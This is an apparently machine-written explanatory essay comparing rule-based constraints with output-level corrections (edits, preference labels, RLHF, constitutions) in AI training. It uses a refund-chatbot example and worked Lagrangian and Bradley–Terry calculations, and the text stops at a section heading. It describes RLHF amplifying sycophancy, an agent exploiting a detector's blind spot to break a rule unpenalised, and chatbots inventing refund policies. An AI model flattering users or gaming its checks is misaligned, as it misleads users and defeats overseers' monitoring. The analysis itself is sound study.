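# Human judgment as training constraints and as corrections of model outputs

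## The two routes and how to tell them apart

Machine-learning systems learn most of their behaviour from data, but people also give them direct guidance in two main ways. They can state a limit, rule or principle that training must follow, or they can judge individual outputs by rewriting an answer, replacing a forecast or marking one of two replies as better. Game designers, for example, limit how often a computer-controlled character may do something, while sales planners overrule forecasts. Companies that build large language models (the text-generating systems under ChatGPT and Claude) do both, publishing long documents of principles and gathering human verdicts on single answers. The two ways differ in how much of a person's knowledge gets into the system and how far that person's mistakes spread through it.

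Suppose an online shop's support assistant, a language model, promises refunds too freely. This is expensive because courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invent, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The assistant promises a refund in 30 of every 100 conversations about returns, and the owner thinks only 10 of those 30 customers should get one.

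The owner can cap refund promises at 10 in 100 and train the assistant again. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward for each, and gradually changes its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to collect more reward. In this shop the reward might come from customers' satisfaction scores, which would explain why the assistant promises so many refunds. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add such caps when training video-game characters. The designer states how often an event may occur, and the training procedure finds the penalty for it. The penalty rises while the event occurs too often. Once the rate drops below the cap, the penalty falls and training returns to the main task. Specialists call such a problem a constrained Markov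 decision process and the changing penalty a Lagrange multiplier. With this method, the owner doesn't have to guess the penalty or read any conversations.

The cap that Roy and colleagues describe applies to the average over everything the system does, so the assistant could stay within a limit of 10 promises in 100 and still make all 10 to the wrong customers. A narrower rule, such as no refunds on goods returned after thirty days, would leave less to chance but would still cover many conversations the owner has never seen.

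The other remedy is to read the hundred conversations and delete the twenty promises that should not be there. Each edit identifies a particular customer, which the cap could not do. After the owner sends the corrected replies, the assistant will still make promises just as freely tomorrow unless the owner also trains it on the edits. That training will change its behavior, but exactly how depends on what it learns from twenty examples.

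The cap is a *constraint*, a human statement about a whole class of behaviour that training must respect. The struck-out promises are *corrections*, each a human judgment on one output. A correction can be an edit (a person's rewritten version), an override, or a preference label, which records only that a person judged one output better than another.

### Scope, timing and force

Discussions of rules and feedback tend to conflate three questions. One concerns scope, meaning whether the person judges a class of cases or a single output. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, distinguishes feedback on instances, such as a critique or a preference, from feedback on features of behaviour, which includes constraints. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as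 one stretch of behaviour plus a change to it, and a description as some features plus a value, which applies to every situation and action with those features.

Another way to tell the routes apart is by whether the judgment enters before training ends or after the output exists. A rule can come before any output, so, as Metz and colleagues note, it can deal with situations that have not yet arisen. The shop's owner can forbid free replacements before the assistant has ever offered one, but can edit an offer only after the assistant has made it. A judgment can also meet both conditions, because a developer can collect judgments on outputs and then continue training. Most of the confusion about preference labels comes from this overlap.

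The last distinction is force, meaning whether the judgment is binding or data can outweigh it. For example, a manager who thinks a sales forecast is too low can replace the model's number with their own, which then stands however poor the manager's record is (a direct adjustment). Alternatively, the firm can feed the manager's view into the model as one input among others, and the model learns how much weight to give it from its past accuracy (learned weighting).

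Expert judgment can mix the features one might expect of constraints (general, early and binding) with those one might expect of corrections (single, late and advisory). *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted whether an IT company would win a contract against a rival bidder. It was over 90% accurate on deals outside its training data. Salespeople held that the more a rival charges, the less likely the rival is to win, and at ordinary prices the model's predictions followed this rule. At high prices, which were rare in the records, the predictions were erratic or even contradicted it. The remedy was to adjust the predictions without changing the trained model, giving the salespeople's rule more weight the less a deal resembled the training data. The salespeople's judgment was therefore general, but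 it was applied late and could be outweighed.

### How a judgment gets into a language model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can write one down for most of what people want from a language model. Metz and colleagues remark that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from examples. The developer has the model write two replies to the same message, and a person, usually a paid annotator, marks the better one. Once there are enough of these preference labels, the developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies that people chose. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write replies that score well, usually with a penalty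 for changing too much from its starting point. No person reads most of these new replies, so the reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgments, even on messages unlike any the annotators saw.

With a constitution, a written set of principles, a model can do much of that labelling. In Constitutional AI, the method used by Claude's developer, Anthropic, the model critiques and revises its own responses using the principles during training, so training does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). In the shop, the principle might be "promise only what our returns policy allows". The model drafts a reply, checks it against the principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten reply becomes training material. The model can also rank replies by the principles. When Anthropic announced a new constitution in January 2026, it listed such rankings among the training data that Claude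 produces from the document. A principle written for every conversation thus shapes the trained model's behaviour through many judgments that a model makes about single replies.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) kept a list of principles fixed and changed only how it was applied to pairs of answers. A language model acting as judge and a majority vote picked the same answer 73% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so the principles had some effect but left a good deal to the method of applying them. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem and addresses it by turning a constitution into a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria whose weighted sum serves as the reward. A developer can then see and change each weight.

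### Where the common forms fall

| Form of judgment | Scope | Timing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A class of cases | Before training ends | Binding on the average, provided training finds a policy that meets it |
| Constitution | All conversations | Before training ends, largely through a model's judgments on outputs | A few absolute prohibitions; otherwise principles to weigh |
| Preference label | One output against another | After the outputs exist, before training ends | Other labels can outweigh it |
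| Edit used for training | One output | After the output exists, before the next round of training ends | Binding on that output; other data can outweigh it elsewhere |
| Edit never used for training | One output | After the output exists | Binding on that output, with no effect elsewhere |

The entry for constitutions describes what developers intend more than what they achieve. Anthropic reserves "hard constraints" for a few things that Claude should never do, such as giving serious help with a bioweapons attack, and leaves most of the rest to the model's judgment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public rulebook for its models, separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Yet training may fail to instill even a rule that no user can override. OpenAI says its models depart from the rulebook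 because training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite, because it cannot cover every situation, and because a model may learn to give the right answer for a reason that fails to carry over to new cases. Anthropic likewise says that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution. Outsiders have little means of judging how reliably these texts constrain the models, and Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objected that the constitution gives little context on how it is used in training.

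Edits need two rows because a rewritten reply may only be sent to a customer, or developers may also use it to train the model, which affects every later reply. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on an edit. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the edited text as preferred to the original, or train the model to reduce the amount of rewriting. The second option turns the edit into a preference label that comes from someone who needed the text, rather than from an annotator paid to compare pairs of answers.

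Preference labels are hard to classify because the annotator corrects a single output, but the label's effect on the model is close to that of a constraint. Suppose an annotator sees two replies to a customer with a cracked kettle, one promising a refund and one asking for a photograph, and marks the second. That is a judgment on one output, so it is a correction by the definition above. But the reward model also has to score replies about shoes and late parcels, so it must generalize from the label without being told the reason for it. The annotator may have disliked the refund, or preferred the second reply because it was shorter or more polite. Clifford and colleagues note that each label records a choice and not the rationale behind it. Gaebler and colleagues object that labels combine several considerations into one verdict and so obscure what the reward depends on. From many such verdicts,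 the reward model forms something very like a general rule, which no one has written or approved.

Labels on model outputs can also be turned into constraints. Clifford and colleagues examined methods that compress a set of labels into a short written constitution. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) also used the reasons people gave for their choices, and added general principles drawn from their statements about what they value in AI. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one derived by the earlier method. Because the new method added both reasons and principles, the result doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, but it fits the suspicion that labels alone leave out useful information. Other methods, such as Safe RLHF, combine limits with preference labels from the start.

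### Bias, noise and private information

People will make mistakes whichever route they take, and the kind of mistake matters a good deal. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin to explain the difference between bias, noise and information. Someone tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should answer 0.25. One who has seen the first toss will answer 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail, and these answers reflect information because they vary with the outcome. A forecaster who has seen neither toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0.36 in every round. This forecaster is biased, because the error is in the same direction across cases. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also answer 0 or 0.5. These answers are correct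 on average but worthless in any given round, because their variation is noise, unrelated to the outcome.

Averaging reduces noise but not bias. A hundred forecasters misled by a hundred different tosses will average out near 0.25, while a hundred who believe in the 60% coin will still average 0.36. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved forecasts of world events almost entirely by reducing noise. In the shop, a reviewer who is stricter before lunch adds noise to the edits. A team that distrusts complaints about clothing adds bias, and hiring more people who share that distrust will not reduce it.

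OpenAI says that specific guidance compresses many judgment calls and reduces variation across similar prompts, which is a fair argument for writing rules down. But people write the guidance, and what they write can depend on the day. If the owner meant to cap refunds at 10 in 100 but carelessly wrote 5, the mistake was noise when the owner made it, but it biases every later conversation. People's stated principles are also not always settled views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may get different levels of agreement, though they are logically equivalent.

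The main reason to ask a person is that they may have private information, meaning something relevant that the model's data does not contain. Suppose the supplier has just told the shop's owner about a batch of kettles with faulty switches. The owner can now distinguish between two kettle complaints that look identical to the assistant. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* presents a method for such cases, which uses human judgment to separate inputs that an algorithm cannot tell apart. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people only how far the algorithm should shift its forecast to account for what they know and it does not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. With language models, the missing information is often what people want, which past conversations may not reveal.

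The kettle example also shows that neither route is better by definition. A cap of 10 refunds in 100 uses none of what the supplier said, while the rule "refund every kettle from the March batch" uses all of it, if the owner thinks to write it. An edit applies that information only to the one customer whose complaint the owner happens to read, and a preference label conveys it only if the reward model infers the reason.

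### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The evidence therefore has to show which route makes better use of what people know and which spreads their biases further. The same route could easily do both, since a method that carries people's beliefs into many conversations will spread the false ones as widely as the true ones.

A clean test would hold fixed the people, what they know, and the effort they spend, but all of these can easily vary. A company's own staff tend to write its constitution while paid annotators supply the labels, so comparing the two partly compares different groups of people. An editor can see the customer's message while the person who sets a cap sees only the monthly totals, so a difference in results may come from the information each had. Effort can also differ greatly, since writing one sentence takes minutes and producing ten thousand labels takes months.

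To test this with the refund assistant, the shop could give twenty support managers the same transcripts and note about the kettles, then divide them at random. Half would write rules and limits for two hours while the other half edited replies. The shop would train one copy of the assistant on each half's work and test both copies on new conversations for which it already knows the right answer. The number of kettle refunds each copy wrongly refuses would show how much of the managers' knowledge it failed to learn. To measure how far bias spreads, the shop would choose in advance a bias the managers share, such as distrust of complaints about clothing, and count the new conversations in which it changes the reply. Few studies come close to this design, so for each result it matters a great deal who gave the judgments, what they could see and how long they took.

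## What the mathematics says about errors in constraints and in labels

Because such experiments are rare, it helps to calculate what effect a mistake of known size should have. The effect depends largely on whether the mistake is in a constraint or in a label. The harm from a slightly wrong limit can be calculated from the weight training gives that limit. A bias in preference labels may do little harm if it is smaller than the real difference between the answers, but it may reverse the system's choice if it is larger.

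### The price of a limit

A policy $\pi$ earns an expected reward $J_R(\pi)$ and runs up an expected cost $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ for each thing $k$ that a person wants to limit. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for every } k .$$

The person supplies the limits $d_k$. Roy and colleagues point out that if the cost is 1 whenever the agent does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the rate of that behaviour. A limit of 0.2 then means the agent may do it at most 20% of the time.

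Ordinary training algorithms raise a single number, so the usual method folds the limits into the reward. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_k \lambda_k\,\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\bigr),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,$$

where each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the policy that makes $\mathcal{L}$ largest when the multipliers are set to make it smallest. If a policy breaks limit $k$, the bracket is positive and a growing $\lambda_k$ pushes $\mathcal{L}$ down without end, so that policy cannot win. If a policy keeps every limit, no bracket is positive, the smallest $\mathcal{L}$ comes from multipliers that make every term zero, and only the reward remains. The winner is therefore the best policy that respects the limits.

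In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy for a while on the reward minus $\lambda_k$ per unit of cost, measures the costs, and then updates each multiplier:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k)\bigr\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. This is the refund cap's penalty, which rises and falls but never drops below zero.

Take an agent with two actions. The fast one earns 10 and always incurs one unit of cost, while the careful one earns 6 and incurs none. An agent that acts fast with probability $p$ earns $6+4p$ on average and incurs a cost of $p$. With a limit of 0.2, the best it can do is act fast 20% of the time and earn 6.8. The Lagrangian is

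$$6+4p-\lambda(p-0.2)=6+0.2\lambda+(4-\lambda)\,p .$$

If $\lambda$ is below 4, the agent does best by always acting fast, and if it is above 4, by never doing so. A 20% mixture is optimal only at 4, where the two actions are equally good, so the multiplier is 4. Nobody could get this mixture by picking a penalty in advance, because 3.9 produces an agent that is always fast and 4.1 produces one that is always careful.

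Suppose the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the agent adjusts fully in each round, acting fast when there is a tie. At first the agent acts fast and its cost exceeds the limit by 0.8, so the multiplier rises by 0.8 a round and reaches 4 after five rounds. The agent acts fast once more, which raises the multiplier to 4.8. It then acts carefully, with a cost 0.2 below the limit, and the multiplier takes four rounds to fall back to 4, where the cycle repeats. Within this cycle the agent acts fast in one round out of five, which is exactly the permitted 20%, but it keeps switching between fast and careful behavior.

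Real policies change more gradually but can swing in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this oscillation and notes that the policy violates its constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly. It describes one remedy, by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in which the multiplier also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

If the person mistakenly writes 0.1 instead of 0.2, the agent acts fast 10% of the time and earns 6.4. It loses 0.4, which is the multiplier of 4 times the error of 0.1. The multiplier is the reward lost for each unit by which someone tightens the limit.

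That reading also holds for problems with many more than two actions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the Lagrangian method reaches the same reward as the original constrained problem, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with a margin. The proof uses the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose reward and costs are the average of theirs, which makes the best attainable reward a concave function of the limits. In the two-action example, the most the agent can get from the Lagrangian is $10-0.8\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 4 and $6+0.2\lambda$ when it is above. This maximum is lowest at $\lambda=4$, where it equals 6.8. For neural networks the match is approximate, and it improves as the network can represent more policies.

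Concavity also means that the multiplier is reliable only for small errors. Suppose the agent has a third, brisk action that earns 8 at a cost of 0.2. Under a limit of 0.3, it acts briskly seven times in eight and fast once in eight, earns 8.25, and faces a multiplier of 2.5. Someone who mistakenly tightened the limit to 0.1 would expect from that multiplier to lose 0.5. The reward actually falls by 1.25, to 7, because the agent now has to replace brisk actions with careful ones, which loses more reward for each unit of cost removed. Tightening a limit always lowers the reward by at least as much as the multiplier predicts, and loosening it raises the reward by at most that much.

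A limit that is too loose is harder to notice. If the person writes 0.3 in the two-action example, reward rises to 7.2, which looks like an improvement, but the rate of violations rises too. The multiplier doesn't reveal the harm, because it measures only how much reward is lost by tightening the limit. An impossible limit is noticeable sooner. If even the careful action incurred a cost 30% of the time, no policy could meet a limit of 0.2, and the multiplier would keep rising throughout training.

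### When the limit is right and the measurement is wrong

Suppose the limit of 0.2 is correct but the detector that counts violations misses half of them at random. An agent that acts fast 40% of the time then has a measured rate of 20%, which meets the limit, although the true rate is double the limit. With a limit of $d$, a detector that catches a share $q$ of violations allows a true rate of $d/q$. The reward rises from 6.8 to 7.6. The multiplier settles at 8 because the penalty for each detected violation must be twice as large, but only someone who expected a multiplier of 4 would recognize this as a sign of error.

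Random misses loosen the limit by a fixed factor, but systematic misses can remove it entirely. If two fast actions both earn a reward of 10 and the detector never registers one of them, the agent learns to use that one all the time because it carries no penalty. The detector then records no violations, the multiplier drops to zero, and the agent breaks the rule in every round. The difference between noise and bias therefore matters for constraints too.

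The world may also change after training. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, observe that a policy can satisfy its constraints in the training environment and easily violate them in the real one. If the careful action causes a violation one time in ten in real use, the 20% agent has a violation rate of 28%, even though the limit was set correctly. Their algorithm is designed to find policies that stay within the limit even when the two environments differ.

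Current methods for training large models make it harder to read a multiplier as the amount of reward that offsets one unit of constraint violation. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's score is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if developers subtract the penalties from the reward before rescaling, raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation, and therefore the weight of the reward and of every other constraint. The paper's method instead rescales the reward and each constraint's measure of violation separately, then combines them using the multipliers. Because of the rescaling, a multiplier of 4 still does not mean that one unit of violation offsets four units of reward.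 Training became more stable and kept closer to the limits, but Girgis and colleagues note that it no longer optimizes exactly the original Lagrangian.

As the refund cap showed, a limit on the average does not determine which cases use up the allowance. Some designers therefore train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each situation. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can wrongly penalize safe situations near hazards, and as the policy changes it can lose penalties for situations that are still dangerous. Even when a person has stated the rule exactly, the network extends it to new situations by their similarity to others, which is how preference labels always generalize.

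### How a biased label becomes a reversed choice

The standard account of preference labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

The probability that a labeler prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers train the reward model to find the scores that make the collected labels most probable.

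Suppose output A is worse than output B by 0.5. Fair labellers would choose A about 38% of the time. But if A flatters the labellers, and the flattery raises their estimate of its score by 1.0, they choose A about 62% of the time, as if it were better by 0.5. A reward model trained on ten of these labels might still learn the right order by luck, but with unlimited labels it would score A exactly 0.5 above B. Collecting more data therefore only makes the wrong order more certain.

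The language model then trains on that reward. The usual objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The best policy for this objective has a known formula, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write as

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

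with $\pi_0$ for the model before this stage of training. If the model starts with equal odds of giving A or B and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become $e^{0.5/0.1}=e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The model gives answer A about 99% of the time. Fair labels would have made it give B equally often. A penalty of 1 would have reproduced the labellers' own 62%, so the near-certainty comes from optimizing hard against a modest preference.

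A similar effect occurs without the KL formula. Suppose a developer instead lets the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. From the same equal odds, seven answers are enough for the flattering one to be selected 99% of the time. The result does depend on the starting odds. If the model had originally given answer A only once in a thousand replies, the same reward and penalty would raise that to about 13%.

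Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove general versions of these results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that light optimization increases sycophancy whenever the agreeing answers a model already produces score higher on average than the correcting ones. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, this happens exactly when their log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average, across pairs where one answer agrees and the other corrects.

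Average log-odds can favour a different outcome from a count of wins. Suppose that labellers favour agreement 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in a tenth because the error is so blatant. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences in the others. Strong optimization can undo this protection against favouring agreement because it depends increasingly on the highest scores, so a few flattering answers with extreme scores are enough to shift the result back towards agreement.

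### Random flips shrink the gap

Errors unrelated to what the answers contain behave differently. Return to fair labellers, who prefer B 62% of the time, and let a clerk flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded preference for B is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.62+\varepsilon\times 0.38 .$$

With 20% of labels flipped, 57% of the labels favor B, and the reward model learns a lead of 0.30 for B, where the true lead is 0.50. With 40% flipped, the lead shrinks to 0.10. The lead stays positive until half the labels are flipped, when it reaches zero. After training with a penalty of 0.1, the model gives B 99% of the time with clean labels, 95% with 20% flipped, and 73% with 40% flipped.

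Averaging does not undo all of this damage. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that flipped labels have different log-odds from clean ones, however many labels there are. They correct for this with a formula that uses the flip rate $\varepsilon$, which the developer has to know or estimate. Even then, their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At a flip rate of 40%, $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is 5, so the same guarantee takes 25 times as many labels as it would with no flips.

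*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks every pair of answers correctly, the policy trained on it improves on the one it started from, even if the scores are wrong, as they are when the gap between them has shrunk. The proof assumes unlimited data. With limited data, label errors also make the ranking less accurate. In a test using 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that tended to favour the larger digit, a reward model trained with the standard loss ordered 89.8% of new pairs correctly when the labels were clean but 58.3% when 40% were flipped. The best alternative loss tested reached 70.8%.

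All this assumes that the flips are independent of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes often are not, since people are more likely to confuse two similar answers than two very different ones. The flattery example departs further from independence, because labellers choose the worse answer in that pair more than half the time. An overall error rate can hide this. If one pair in ten contains flattery, and labellers mislabel those pairs 62% of the time and the others 5% of the time, the overall error rate is only about 11%, but the reward model still learns the wrong order for every flattering pair.

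Methods built to cope with noisy labels can fail when the errors have a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares labels flipped at random with labels flipped according to the answers' length. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method that models noise did worse than plain direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on labels without a separate reward model.

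Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions may cause annotators to share errors. Lasting strain may change which answers annotators prefer, and if it shifts everyone's judgment in the same direction, averaging their labels does not remove the shift. Correlated errors also reduce the precision gained by collecting more labels. By the usual statistical formula, the average of 1,000 labels whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is only about as precise as the average of 10 independent labels. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but contains no measurements, so the size of the effect, if there is one, is unknown.

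### Repairing labels with a limit

Constraints and labels can also work together. Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint that prevents training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. The constraint works as a penalty on agreement, and they derive the smallest penalty that suffices. For the two answers above, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels A's false lead. The model then gives A half the time, as it did before training.

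This stops the bias from spreading but does not recover what the labellers knew. B is better by 0.5, and an unbiased reward would have led the model to give B 99% of the time. Reaching that rate would take a penalty of 1.0, equal to the flattery bonus, and a developer would have to measure the bias to know that number. The penalty also needs a detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their views without stating them. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may exploit its systematic errors, which is the same problem as the blind spot in the case of the two fast actions.

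### How far each error travels

The effect of an error depends on both its size and the number of cases it touches. Suppose the online shop handles 10,000 conversations about returns a month, and in 1,000 of them the customer deserves a refund. If the owner mistakenly caps refunds at 5 in 100 conversations instead of 10, at least 500 deserving customers don't get one. The error affects every conversation that the cap covers and no others. The owner can work out the damage from the text of the rule, provided that training enforces it.

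If the shop's annotators distrust complaints about clothing, their error has no such written boundary. It extends to every conversation that the reward model treats as similar, which might include only complaints about coats, complaints about coats and shoes, or any message saying that something doesn't fit. The reward model may also have learned to respond to something that often accompanies these complaints, such as an emotional tone. The bias would then also affect emotional complaints about other products, such as broken kettles.

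A mistaken edit affects only one customer if developers don't train on it. Once they train on edits, the number of customers those edits affect depends on the training method, which has its own theory.

An incorrect cap always affects everything it covers, whereas better labels on similar cases can outweigh a biased one. But errors in a written cap are easier to see. Anyone who knows the right number can compare it with the one in the document, while a developer has to test a reward model to find out what it has learned about clothing.

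### Treating every kind of guidance as a choice

The Bradley–Terry model covers only comparisons, and the CMDP only limits. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one framework. They treat whatever a person does as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour by the machine, and the person picks better options with higher probability:

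$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\,b\,r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\,b\,r(\psi(c'))}} .$$

The number $b$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At $b=0$ the choice is random, and when $b$ is large the person almost never errs. People who choose this way are called Boltzmann-rational. With two options and $b=1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Kinds of feedback differ in their set of options and their grounding. An annotator who compares two answers chooses between those two. A person who pushes a robot's arm away from a vase chooses among all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding turns the push into a smoothly altered path. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so their choice shows that they preferred the robot standing still from then on to what it was about to do. An instruction such as "do not go over the water" is a choice among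 things the person might have said, and its grounding is the set of routes that fit the words. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* later used the same formalism for six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions.

This gives a way to compare how much information each route can convey. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while an instruction picked from a thousand possible ones can carry about ten, so one instruction could in principle convey as much as many labels. In a CMDP, the agent must meet the limit whatever the reward. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, an instruction is evidence about the reward, and enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. A mistaken instruction therefore does less lasting harm than in a CMDP, but a correct one offers a weaker guarantee.

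### When the assumed person is not the real one

Every inference of this kind depends on a description of the person, which may be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

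The researchers simulated such mistakes on small grids where a robot had to learn how much a person minded crossing lava. The errors cancel on average if the robot overestimates the person's options as often as it underestimates them, and the person would have made the same choice either way. The worst results came when the robot wrongly thought the person could choose the best option. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and learned a badly wrong reward.

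Labels have an advantage over edits that has little to do with bias. The annotator's options are on the screen, so the learner knows exactly what the annotator rejected. With an edit, the learner has to assume what the editor's options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong. A support manager with thirty seconds per reply might fix the refund and leave a clumsy opening sentence. A learner that assumes the manager could have written anything will take that sentence as approved.

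The description can also be wrong about how people choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various irrational habits and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct description of the habit and once assuming Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the habits, so systematic errors do much less harm if the learner's description includes them. For instance, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't see a better one further off. A learner that assumes they saw both infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

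No description of how people behave is perfect, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the description does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The discouraging theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions there is a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. However, this person must deviate from the learner's assumptions at precisely the observed actions, and real people don't usually err that way.

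The encouraging theorem assumes, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones, so the bound tightens as the assumed choices get closer to the real ones.

The test results were consistent with the encouraging theorem. Some tests used simulated people who underestimated chance, undervalued the future or were still learning the task. Small errors in modeling these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash short of the pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model of the player became more like the real players.

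A bounded error in the reward can still be large enough to reverse a choice. For the two answers above, the divergence between biased and fair labelling is only about 0.12. If the score difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the theorem limits its squared error to about 1.04. The actual squared error is 1.0, so the bound holds, but the model still gives the wrong answer 99% of the time. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward rather than in the resulting behaviour, because some environments magnify small errors in the reward.

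### What the theory cannot supply

The numbers in these examples are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. With a flattery bonus of 0.4 instead of 1.0, B would keep a lead of 0.1 and the model would give B, the right answer, 73% of the time, which is worse than 99% but still a majority. Biased labels can weaken a model's judgment or reverse it, depending on how large the bias is compared with the real differences in quality. The equations do not determine that relative size. When Shapira and colleagues scored prepared answers with publicly available reward models, agreement with a user's mistake scored higher than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Reversals are evidently common, though the correction still scored higher on most prompts.

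Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased towards sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. If so, users' edits and ratings are more biased in this way than outside annotators' judgments, though users may know much more about what they needed.

Several of the proofs also assume a single correct reward, and some assume unlimited data or perfect optimization. Real annotators disagree about what a good answer is. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

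Even less is known about errors in limits. The work on labels describes labellers' mistakes in detail, with flip rates, biases and misperceived options, but Paternain and colleagues, like Roy and colleagues, take the limits $d_k$ as given and ask how to satisfy them. Their mathematics can be used to calculate the effect of an error of 0.1 in a limit, but not to find out whether a game designer or a shop owner typically misses by 0.01 or by 0.3.

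## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

In a simulation, researchers can count every time an agent breaks a limit, so they can check whether stating the limit produces the behaviour a designer wanted. Roy and colleagues did this at the games company Ubisoft. Their computer-controlled character had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

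### Stated limits against hand-set penalties

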